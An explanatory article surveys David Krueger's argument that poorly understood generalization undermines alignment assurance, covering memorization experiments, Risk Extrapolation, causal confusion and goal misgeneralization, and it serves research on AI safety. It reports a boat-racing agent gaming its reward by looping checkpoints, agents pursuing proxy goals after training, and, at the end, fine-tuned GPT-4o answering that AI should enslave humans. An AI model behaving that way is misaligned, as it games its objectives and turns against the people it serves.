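# David Krueger's argument that poorly understood generalization undermines alignment assurances

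## The argument as Krueger first set it out, 2017 to 2021

David Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. His work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to Mila's profile *David Scott Krueger*. He also founded Evitable, which Democracy Now!'s page *David Krueger* describes as a nonprofit that educates the public about the risks of AI. Since his doctoral years he has argued that nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict how a trained system will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on, so good results in training and testing are weak grounds for trusting it. His public statements in 2026 still rest on that argument.

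Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Programmers do not write the rules that such a system follows. They set up a deep neural network, which is a mathematical function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure adjusts those values until the outputs fit a set of examples. In its ordinary form, empirical risk minimization (ERM), training looks for the function h with the smallest average error over the n training examples:

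(1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as a photograph, and yᵢ is the right answer for it. People want right answers for photographs that were not in the training set. Generalization is how a trained model behaves on such inputs.

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from other animals, using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. The network could fit these photographs equally well by responding to the shape of a cow or to green at the bottom of the picture, so the average above does not distinguish the two solutions. Developers usually test the network on photographs held back from training, but this does not distinguish them either. The held-back photographs are in-distribution, which means they come from the same source and have the same statistics, so cows stand on grass there too.

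The difference appears when someone photographs a cow on a beach. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), cites work by Beery and colleagues in which image classifiers did not recognize cows in that setting. Such a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source with different statistics from the training data. A change of this kind between training and use is called a distribution shift. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other circumstances. When many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the problem is called underspecification.

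### The memorization study

Krueger came to the subject through a puzzle about ordinary, in-distribution generalization, which is why neural networks do well on new examples when they can evidently memorize their training data. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, so there was no pattern to find, and the networks still reached roughly 100 percent accuracy on the training set. Networks of the same kind generalize well when the labels are real, even though textbooks taught that a model with more adjustable values than training examples would memorize the examples and do badly on new ones.

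In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks also memorize real data. Krueger was one of four joint first authors. The study grew out of a workshop paper he had conceived, and he ran the experiments on easy examples and on network capacity. The team used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and made corrupted copies, replacing either the true labels with random ones or the pictures with random noise. They defined memorization as the way networks behave when trained on these copies, and looked for the same behaviour on the real images.

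In one experiment they trained a small network for a single pass through the data, from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If the network were memorizing by brute force, every example should be about equally hard. On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong, as one would expect if the easy ones share a pattern that it learns early. When noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than they would by chance.

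In another experiment, the team put random labels on between 20 and 80 percent of the training set. Accuracy on held-back images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training examples, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. The learned function also grew more complicated over this period. The team measured complexity by the share of images for which a change too small for a person to see could flip the network's answer, and that share rose sharply once the network began fitting the wrong labels. So networks learn simple patterns first and memorize later, which also explains why stopping training early helps when some labels are wrong.

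It does not explain why networks generalize at all, as Arpit and colleagues acknowledged: given that networks can fit noise, "it is unclear why they find generalizable solutions on real data." They believed that layered representations help, and found that the answer depends on the data as well as on the network and the training procedure. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites findings that memorization need not lead to poor generalization, and one that high test accuracy requires it. It also reports no consensus on which parts of a network memorize.

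Another limit, which matters more for Krueger's later argument, is that the study measured accuracy on images of the same kind as the training images. Learning simple patterns first helps if the network learns the shape of a cow, but it could instead learn the green at the bottom of the picture, which is also a simple pattern.

### The thesis of 2021

Krueger's thesis combines four papers, including the memorization study, with a long introduction on AI alignment. He mostly uses "alignment" to mean that a system does what its user intends, and "intent alignment" to mean only that it tries to. He acknowledges that he did not choose the four projects mainly for their relevance to existential risk. In the introduction, he interprets them in retrospect as relevant to that risk and develops his argument about generalization.

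Krueger writes that high performance on machine learning benchmarks is often a good indicator of what a system is capable of, but not of whether it is aligned, because systems often reach high scores in ways nobody expected. One of his examples is a program that played a boat-racing game and earned points for crossing checkpoints. It learned to cross the same checkpoint again and again, crashing as it went and making no progress in the race. Its score measured a different skill from the one the designers had in mind.

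Krueger argues that nobody can guarantee good performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data without making assumptions about that data. In the cow example, a user who wanted a pasture detector could have trained it on the same photographs with the same labels. Assuming that a cow stays a cow when the background changes would establish that the detector should use shape, but that assumption doesn't come from the photographs. Krueger also cites a systematic evaluation by Schott and colleagues, in which a wide variety of deep learning methods failed to reliably predict the basic properties that vary between images when the data were OOD, even though the training labels gave the values of those properties.

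Krueger then draws a distinction that matters for alignment in particular, writing that "generalizing well and generalizing like a human need not be the same thing." His evidence is adversarial examples, images that look like one thing to a person but that a network classifies as something else. Ilyas and colleagues had found that the patterns responsible are real features of the data that help predict the right label, although people do not see them. A network that uses such features isn't making a mistake by the standard of its test. Krueger also imagines a system whose concepts are better than human ones. This would be a gain in capability but a problem for alignment, since people could not follow the system's reasons and would have to decide whether to trust it without them. In a statement of research interests from his time at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*,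 he asks how to get deep learning systems "to generalize in the ways we intend", which is a narrower demand than getting them to generalize well.

Krueger argues that this is dangerous because systems pass through a stage of apparent alignment as alignment techniques improve. An apparently aligned system does its task well enough to look useful, but it has critical failure modes that nobody has detected, perhaps because they are rare, subtle or slow to show. The grass detector is apparently aligned for as long as its users stay on the farm. This stage comes between insufficient alignment, where a system understands its task too poorly to look useful, and sufficient alignment, where its benefits outweigh the harm from any remaining failures. Better alignment techniques can therefore do harm if they move systems from insufficient to apparent alignment. Krueger thinks that progress in alignment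 would be closer to "an unmitigated good" if people could reliably tell apparent from sufficient alignment.

Krueger takes the term "assurance" from Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2018 divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification is the work of defining what a system should do and communicating that to it. Robustness is the system's ability to cope with the unexpected, including new situations. Assurance is justified confidence that the system will behave as intended. Krueger insists that the first two do not guarantee the third, because even if a system had perfect specification and robustness, people would still want to know that it did. He considers assurance the most technically challenging part of the problem, though he states this as a belief and does not argue for it at length. He did not expect sufficient evidence of safety for highly advanced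 systems "any time soon". He wrote that it might therefore be prudent to delay deploying them significantly, though he granted that the delay could mean forgoing large benefits to health, science and prosperity.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning comes to this:

1. Training and testing show how a model behaves on inputs from the sources that its developers have.
2. Many models can agree on all of those inputs and differ on others.
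3. Systems in use will meet other inputs, because in practice people usually cannot avoid distribution shift.
4. To infer what a given model will do with them, one needs either true assumptions about the new inputs or an understanding of how networks generalize that is good enough to predict it.
5. Nobody has that understanding at present, and nobody has shown that the necessary assumptions hold for advanced AI systems.
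6. So good results in training and testing do not warrant trust that an advanced AI system will stay aligned in use.

The conclusion concerns whether people are justified in trusting a system. These premises allow for a system that always does exactly what its users want, but its users would not be able to know that it does. Krueger's lecture slides *AI Safety and AI Alignment* (2023) distinguish a safe system, which "won't get out-of-control", from a trustworthy one, which people also know won't. Krueger is similarly careful in the thesis, where he says that his arguments about the difficulty of specification "are not meant to be conclusive" and that a flawed specification may lead to nothing worse than poor performance.

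Getting from "no guarantee" to "will fail" would require the further premise that networks probably generalize in harmful ways, which is not among the argument's six steps. Krueger himself notes that the benefit of a delay depends on how likely it is that systems which seem safe are not, but the argument includes no estimate of that likelihood. People move from missing assurance to caution because of the size of the possible loss, which is small for a farm camera and, if Krueger is right about existential risk, about as large as a loss can be for systems that pose it.

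Premise 4 is not alarming by itself. Engineers also need assumptions to guarantee that a bridge will stand next winter, but they can use mechanics and materials science to work out which assumptions matter and how to check them. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5, the claim that deep learning has nothing comparable.

### Does existing theory fill the gap?

Krueger states that premise in his slides: "No theory explains how Deep Learning works". Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, starting with the finding that prompted the memorization study. Wilson argues that the ability to fit noise and still generalize is neither unique to neural networks nor hard to understand.

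One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power of x, which is flexible enough to fit pure noise. If each term carries a penalty that grows with its power, the polynomial will fit a straight line to data that lie on one. It will still fit a wild curve to noise, because there the high-power terms improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that it rules out no solution but favors simple ones when they fit the data. On this view, large neural networks have a similar bias.

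The formal version is a theorem whose ingredients are decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

R̂(h) is the average error of the model h on its n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on fresh ones. Δ is the range of the error, which is 1 if answers count as right or wrong. P(h) is a weight fixed before looking at the data, and one can make it larger for models that take fewer bits to store. A network that fits its data and compresses well must therefore generalize. In an invented example with 50,000 training examples, no training errors, a compressed size of 2,900 bits and δ = 0.05, the error on fresh examples is at most about 14 percent. Lotfi and colleagues, whom Wilson cites, obtained a bound of 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

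This is a good answer to the puzzle of 2016, and it counts against some of what Krueger wrote in his thesis. He said there that the tools of statistical learning theory had so far failed to explain the success of deep learning, and he described those tools mainly as ways of limiting a model's capacity. Wilson can fairly reply that the theory has other tools that do not work by limiting capacity, and that these do distinguish real labels from random ones.

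But the R(h) in the theorem is the expected error on fresh examples *from the same source as the training examples*. The grass detector makes no training errors and takes very few bits to store, so the theorem gives it an excellent guarantee, but only on pastures, because no term in the inequality accounts for beaches. If anything, a preference for short descriptions could favour the grass rule over the shape rule.

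Wilson does discuss extrapolation. In one example, a network that has learned a suitable measure of similarity can recognise that a face is turned by 60 degrees after training only on distant angles. This shows that good OOD behaviour happens, which Krueger does not deny. Wilson also says that researchers can derive useful bounds for a network on problems other than the one it was trained on, but the theorem requires a measured error on examples of the new problem, and nobody has those examples before a shift. Wilson also reports that paths of near-zero training loss connect separately trained solutions and that the models along such a path make different predictions on test points, which is consistent with premise 2. Wilson expressly does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and leaves open, for instance, why larger models are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

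In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the same concern as Krueger. They argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, so standard testing cannot give assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. They want a science that traces how patterns in the data produce structures inside a network, and how those structures produce its behaviour on new inputs.

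Their main theoretical exhibit makes the cow problem worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. Compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

Δλ · log n − d · n

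where Δλ is the amount by which u is simpler and d is the extra loss it incurs per example. The n term wins in the end, but log n can dominate for a long time. If u is 50 units simpler and costs 0.01 more per example, the odds favour the misaligned solution until there are about 54,500 examples. In the cow example the photographs could not tell grass from shape. Here the data do single out the right answer, and a learner can still settle on the wrong one because it is simpler.

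It is uncertain how far this carries over to real training. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the values step by step in the direction that reduces error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to experiments on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) in which training did first approach the simpler solution and then leave it for the more complex one. In those experiments, though, the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized, much as in the 2017 study. A bias toward simpler solutions can evidently help or hurt, and one has to know the task to tell which.

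They also consider two objections to their programme. The first is that trial and error has brought machine learning this far without much theory and may suffice for alignment too. They reply that tinkerers built the first steam engines, but thermodynamics became necessary once higher pressures began to kill people. The second is that the understanding they want may be unattainable, and they concede that this is "quite plausible" for the degree of understanding that safety requires. The relevant concession for premise 5 is that theoretical and empirical knowledge of which structures in a network survive which changes in the data "remains limited".

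Wilson's theory does not extend beyond the training distribution, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have only a plan for one that would. Neither lets a developer examine a trained cow classifier and predict how it will classify cows on a beach. Premise 4 leaves one alternative, which is a well-founded assumption about how the new data will differ from the old. Krueger had tried this himself with a training method called Risk Extrapolation.

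## Risk Extrapolation and the limits of training on fixed data, 2020 to 2022

Developers often have data from more than one source, and Risk Extrapolation (REx) uses the differences between sources. Suppose the cow photographs come from two farms, and cows stand on grass in 90 percent of the pictures from one farm and 80 percent from the other. Ordinary training pools the photographs and ignores which farm each one came from. That information is useful because a rule based on grass makes more mistakes on the second farm, while a rule based on the cow's shape does about equally well on both. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed training a network to make its errors both low and similar across sources, which discourages it from using features whose reliability varies.

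The paper calls each source a domain, and the network's average error in a domain its risk. The team wrote that "generalizing to arbitrary test domains is impossible", so they based the method on the assumption that shifts at test time resemble the differences between the training domains, though possibly larger.

### A worked example

The paper's main illustration is Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues devised in 2019 for a rival method called Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). A network sees handwritten digits in red or green and has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a network that reads every shape correctly scores only 75 percent. Color predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but in the test domain the link between color and label is reversed.

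| Rule | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the training domains are the same size, the average training error is 15 percent for color and 25 percent for shape. Ordinary training (ERM) therefore produces a model that relies on color, which is wrong nine times out of ten at test. A more cautious developer might minimize the error in the worst training domain, but this also favors color, because its worst error is 20 percent and shape's is 25 percent.

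The simpler version of REx, called V-REx, minimizes

β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)) + Σ Rₑ(θ)

θ stands for the network's adjustable values, Rₑ(θ) is its risk in domain e, and m is the number of training domains. Var is the variance of the m risks, and the sum runs over all m domains. The developer chooses β, which is zero or more and sets how heavily differences between the risks count. When β is zero, V-REx is the same as ERM.

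The color rule's risks of 0.1 and 0.2 sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025, so its score is 0.3 + 0.0025β. The shape rule's risks are equal and sum to 0.5, so its score is 0.5 for any β. V-REx selects the rule with the lower score, which is the shape rule once β exceeds 80.

The other version, minimax REx or MM-REx, minimizes

max Σ λₑ Rₑ(θ), subject to Σ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λ_min

The λₑ are weights on the domains, and the developer chooses the lowest weight allowed, λ_min. "Max" means that each rule is scored under the weighting that gives it the highest risk. If λ_min is zero, that weighting puts everything on the rule's worst training domain, and color has the lower risk, as already shown. If λ_min is −0.5, the worst weighting for color is 1.5 on the second domain and −0.5 on the first. Color's weighted risk is then 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, the same as shape's. Once λ_min falls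 below −0.5, MM-REx picks shape.

Negative weights extend the trend between the training domains. Color is ten percentage points less reliable in the second domain than in the first, and the weighted combinations represent hypothetical domains where it is even less reliable. Weights of −7 and 8 give an error of 0.9, which is the color rule's error at test. Colored MNIST therefore fits the assumption behind REx exactly, because the shift from the first training domain to the test domain is eight times the difference between the training domains, in the same direction.

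Real shifts may not follow this pattern. If every cow on both farms wears a yellow ear tag and no other animal does, the tag is perfectly reliable in both domains. REx then does not penalize the network for relying on it, and the network may fail on a farm without tags.

### How well it worked

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
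|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

A network given the digits in grayscale, which therefore could not use color, reached 73.0 percent accuracy at test. By that comparison, REx mostly worked as intended. However, "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" notes that some of the results came from tuning on the test set, which a developer can't do when the test domain is unknown.

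Krueger and his coauthors also proved that a network with equal risks in every domain must rely on the causes of the label, provided that the inputs include all those causes, the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the label is equally predictable for every input. In the linear case, the proof needs three different interventions on each input variable, far more than photographs from two farms would provide.

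The third condition matters in practice. If some pictures are harder than others, perhaps because they are blurred, REx responds as it would to a failure to learn, and may make the network equally bad everywhere. IRM did better than REx on artificial problems of this sort, but REx did better when the mix of inputs also changed between domains, and on two simulated robot tasks with misleading features added.

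DomainBed, a set of benchmarks by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, was a harder trial. Its creators had compared existing methods under the same conditions and found that none reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four cheapest datasets. Three of these contain ordinary images from several sources; PACS, for instance, mixes photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The results, in percent correct, were:

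| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The methods never differ by more than 1.4 points, and REx loses its large advantage on Colored MNIST. The likely reason is that the team chose settings such as β by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. On those data, a network that uses color gets about 85 percent right and one that uses shape gets at most 75 percent, so choosing β this way favors values too low to have any effect. A training method can build in an assumption about how the world will change, but the developer needs a reason from outside the training data to rely on that assumption.

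REx has done better on problems in mechanics. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) tested REx, IRM and a third method on predicting how much energy a block of material stores when stretched. The three methods beat ERM in most cases, though the team still saw a "compelling need" for more robust ones. In one problem, the stiff part of the block was 100 or 90 times as stiff as the rest in training and 75 or 50 times as stiff at test, so the test shift continued the training shift, much as it does in Colored MNIST.

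In his 2021 thesis, Krueger wrote that the principle behind IRM and REx had so far achieved limited success with deep networks. He cited a later in-depth study in which ERM outperformed the specialized techniques once the methodology was sound.

### Why more varied data might not help

A remark in the REx paper explains why collecting data from everywhere, including places like the test domain, should not be expected to make ordinary training work. Krueger thought this remark was the best summary of the paper's theory. What ERM learns depends on how much of the data comes from each domain. Suppose 5 percent of the Colored MNIST training images came from the test domain, where color misleads. The color rule's average error would rise from 15 percent to 18.75 percent, and ERM would still learn color rather than shape. It would learn shape only if the test domain's share passed about 13 percent.

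In 2022 Krueger and Robert Kirk extended this point to large AI models in a post called *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*. They used "scaling hypothesis" to mean the claim that simple training on fixed data will provide a strong foundation for generally competent AI if developers keep increasing the data, computing power and model size. A model is causally confused when it is wrong about what causes what.

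Their example concerns a model that sees whether people wear shorts and buy ice cream, but not whether the sun is out. When it is sunny, 90 percent of people in shorts buy ice cream, and otherwise 25 percent do. If s is the share of shorts-wearers who are out in the sun, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

Suppose one invented town has s = 0.8, where the right prediction is 77 percent, and another has s = 0.2, where it is 38 percent. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both learns to predict 57.5 percent, which is wrong for each town. More data of the same kind makes that figure more precise, and data from a third town moves the average without making it right for the third town. Correct predictions require either training data with the same mix of weather as the place where people will use the model, or labels identifying the town each example came from.

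The confusion does more harm once the model acts. A model tasked with selling ice cream might try to persuade people to wear shorts because the two go together in its data, but this would not increase sales. Krueger and Kirk expected developers to use models trained to predict fixed data to make decisions. The models' own actions would then create situations unlike any in training.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the model's input contains no clues about the weather. If the input gave the town or the month, a large network could learn a different figure for each, and real text contains many such clues. One reader objected that deep networks can also infer hidden causes. The reply was that without labels or data from interventions, nothing would show which of the network's guesses were right.

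They listed several possible remedies for the problem. One was to use methods like REx, though they doubted that these worked in practice and noted that such methods need labeled domains, which may be hard to get. The question they considered most important, and most uncertain, was whether fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training, could correct spurious correlations that a model had already learned.

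### Learning about causes from text

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, replied that language models' training data contain a great deal of human writing about causes, including general warnings, such as that correlation is not causation, and specific facts, such as that the moon causes tides. A model that learned this could make reasonable guesses about what would happen when it began to act, and fine-tuning on real interactions would improve those guesses. Evans added that he had gained most of his own ability to reason about causes by reading scientific books and papers, without running the experiments himself.

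Krueger answered that this could be a claim about behavior or about internal reasoning. He agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but he was "somewhat skeptical" that a reasonable amount of scaling would make them do it robustly. He was more skeptical that a model's internal reasoning would draw on what it had learned from text, though he found the idea plausible. When Evans pointed out that GPT-3, then a leading language model, did well on math word problems it had not been fine-tuned on, Krueger replied that doing well on a certain distribution of problems is very different from doing math robustly. He was more optimistic about models that could use external tools.

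Evans is right that a model that only reads can still learn from interventions, because people write down the results of their experiments. In later, small-scale work, a transformer trained only to predict the next token learned to answer counterfactual questions about artificial causal systems. It had seen only data from these systems, along with answers to such questions about other systems. This shows that a model doesn't have to carry out interventions itself, but not that passive observation is enough, because the data included the results of interventions.

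Krueger's worry about robustness also has some support. In tests on short narratives, language models often mistook the order of events for cause and effect, or relied on remembered facts instead of the story. Simple changes to the wording of the task made their reasoning more robust, so they had at least part of the ability. People's reasoning also depends heavily on how a problem is presented, and they find the same logical rule easier to apply in some settings than in others. Such lapses are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons in an inhuman way.

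### The post's record since 2022

Krueger and Kirk thought causal confusion was likely to stop scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to stop them from being highly competent. They considered even that last outcome likely enough to worry about.

That hasn't happened, and language models have become far more capable since 2022. This is not a clean test of the post, because developers now also train models extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives feedback. The post named that kind of fine-tuning as a possible remedy. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* cites the post in arguing that the laboratories were probably still scaling the wrong thing, because predicting a fixed set of internet data does not teach a model the effects of its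 own actions.

Behavior cloning offers a cleaner test because it trains a system to copy recorded human actions, which is close to the kind of training that Krueger and Kirk had in mind. In a standard example of causal confusion from this field, a driving system learns to brake when its brake light is on, because the two go together in the recordings. Two papers from 2025 still address the problem. *GABRIL* calls causal confusion common in neural networks and uses records of where people look to steer the system toward what matters. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* has a robot's network learn which parts of its input to rely on.

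Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, found that scale itself helps. They first trained small networks on a toy version of the braking problem, in which the right rule is to brake for any obstacle and ignore the light. Networks with more layers learned this rule faster. The team then trained models with up to 1.2 billion adjustable values on thousands of hours of people playing video games. The best model was competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games.

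These models receive the screen and their own previous actions as input, and a model can ignore the screen and repeat its last action. To measure how much a model relies on the screen, the team replaced some video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the past actions the same, and checked how much the model's output changed. A larger change means that the model relies more on the screen. The change generally increased with model size and the amount of data, except when there was very little data.

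This counts against the view that scaling has no effect on causal confusion, but it doesn't refute the argument about shorts and ice cream. In the toy problem, the obstacle is always visible and fully determines the right action, so the causal rule also fits the data best. Krueger and Kirk were concerned with cases where the cause is hidden and no rule fits perfectly. The score for the large models also shows only that a model uses the picture, not that it uses the right part of it, so a model that braked at the sight of a brake light on the screen could score well.

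There is less evidence about human concepts, but Yue and colleagues ran into one relevant problem. Early versions of their model did well on recorded data and badly in live play, partly because the training and live software shrank the images with different functions. People could not see the difference, but the model's behavior depended on it. The team fixed this by making the two functions identical, and reduced other mismatches by adding blur, noise and color changes to the training images. They knew to look for the fault because the model had already played badly in live games.

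## Goal misgeneralization and what training teaches, 2021 to 2026

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a failure in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They called it goal misgeneralization, a term they took from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. This failure is harder for developers to notice than a game-playing model starting to lose in new conditions. Krueger, the paper's last author, joined after the first version appeared and proposed the formal definition and one of the experiments.

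### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The team used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

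During testing, the team put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Running right had always led to the coin in training, and it was apparently easier to learn to do that than to seek the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. Random placement in 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over only the last 20 percent of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

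The share of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that runs right hits some of them by accident. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to say what the original agent learned. Its network had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet when the team made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A developer who looked only at the estimates might have concluded that the agent's goal was to be at the wall.

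### Mazes, keys and chests

Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the experiment that Krueger proposed, the team placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and trained each agent with a larger region than the last. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

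In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

In the last game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In testing, the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

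### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

The boat-racing program in Krueger's thesis scored highly on a reward that did not capture what its designers wanted. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent scored badly on it when tested.

To separate goal misgeneralization from lost competence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. On one, the system is an "agent" that is trying to achieve some goal R. On the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule d for responding to what it observes, with no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

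p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The sums run over all the goals and all the devices under consideration, which is why the paper calls them mixtures. The weights η(R) and η(d) are how plausible each goal or device is before anyone has seen the path. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over the paths it takes, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Under this definition, a system has a goal if a goal explains its behavior well, even if nothing inside the network represents that goal.

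The team tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had scripted to illustrate each kind of failure. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for one that led directly to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized route. So the definition separates clear cases, but the team did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

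These experiments show that a correct reward is not enough to produce the intended goal. They are also concrete examples of Krueger's premise that different solutions can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens in systems people use, because the networks were small and the researchers deliberately built the ambiguity into the games. The agent could not have learned from the CoinRun training levels that the coin mattered and the right-hand end did not. In the yellow-line maze, a person might have made the same choice as the agent.

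Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization to be common, because most real tasks call for varied training and contain proxies, meaning easier goals that usually correlate with the intended one. But they say these conditions don't guarantee it, and that whether it occurs depends mostly on which solutions the network and the training method make more likely.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

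Placing the coin at random fixed the problem in CoinRun because the team knew what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a training method could find the informative levels on its own in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Krueger is one of the paper's seven authors.

Their method relies on regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent is expected to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that minimizes

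max over θ of [ best possible score on θ − score of π on θ ]

where θ is a level. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps looking for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training levels, and reaching it scores 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible can end with this agent, which will fail in almost every level after deployment if the cheese is rarely in the corner there. Under minimax regret, the adversary can pick a level with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also scores within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same set.

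The tests used three grid games adapted from the earlier experiments. The share of informative levels, where the intended goal and the proxy usually call for different actions, ranged from zero to 10 percent, with all-informative training as a comparison. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of the games until that share reached about 10 percent, but in the third game 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that fixed CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. The best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

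However, that version used an exact calculation of the best possible score on each level, which a developer normally has to estimate, for instance from the agent's best score so far on that level. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely got a high score by chance on the informative levels, so this estimate was poor, and the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when there were no informative levels, unless the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

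The proof assumes that the levels available in training include the kinds the agent will meet in use, and that the reward is correct even on the rare ones. A programmer can list every possible maze of a given size, but nobody has a list of every situation a general-purpose assistant could meet. Minimax regret improves on Risk Extrapolation in one respect, because it doesn't require new situations to continue a trend between the old ones. But developers still need to know in advance roughly what the new situations will be.

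### Do language models have the same problem?

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a statement of how the model should behave, and then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. The examples of good behavior did not by themselves determine what the models learned, just as the training levels did not for the CoinRun agent.

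A more surprising result is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments first released in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions, while a newer model, GPT-4.1, did so about half the time after the same training.

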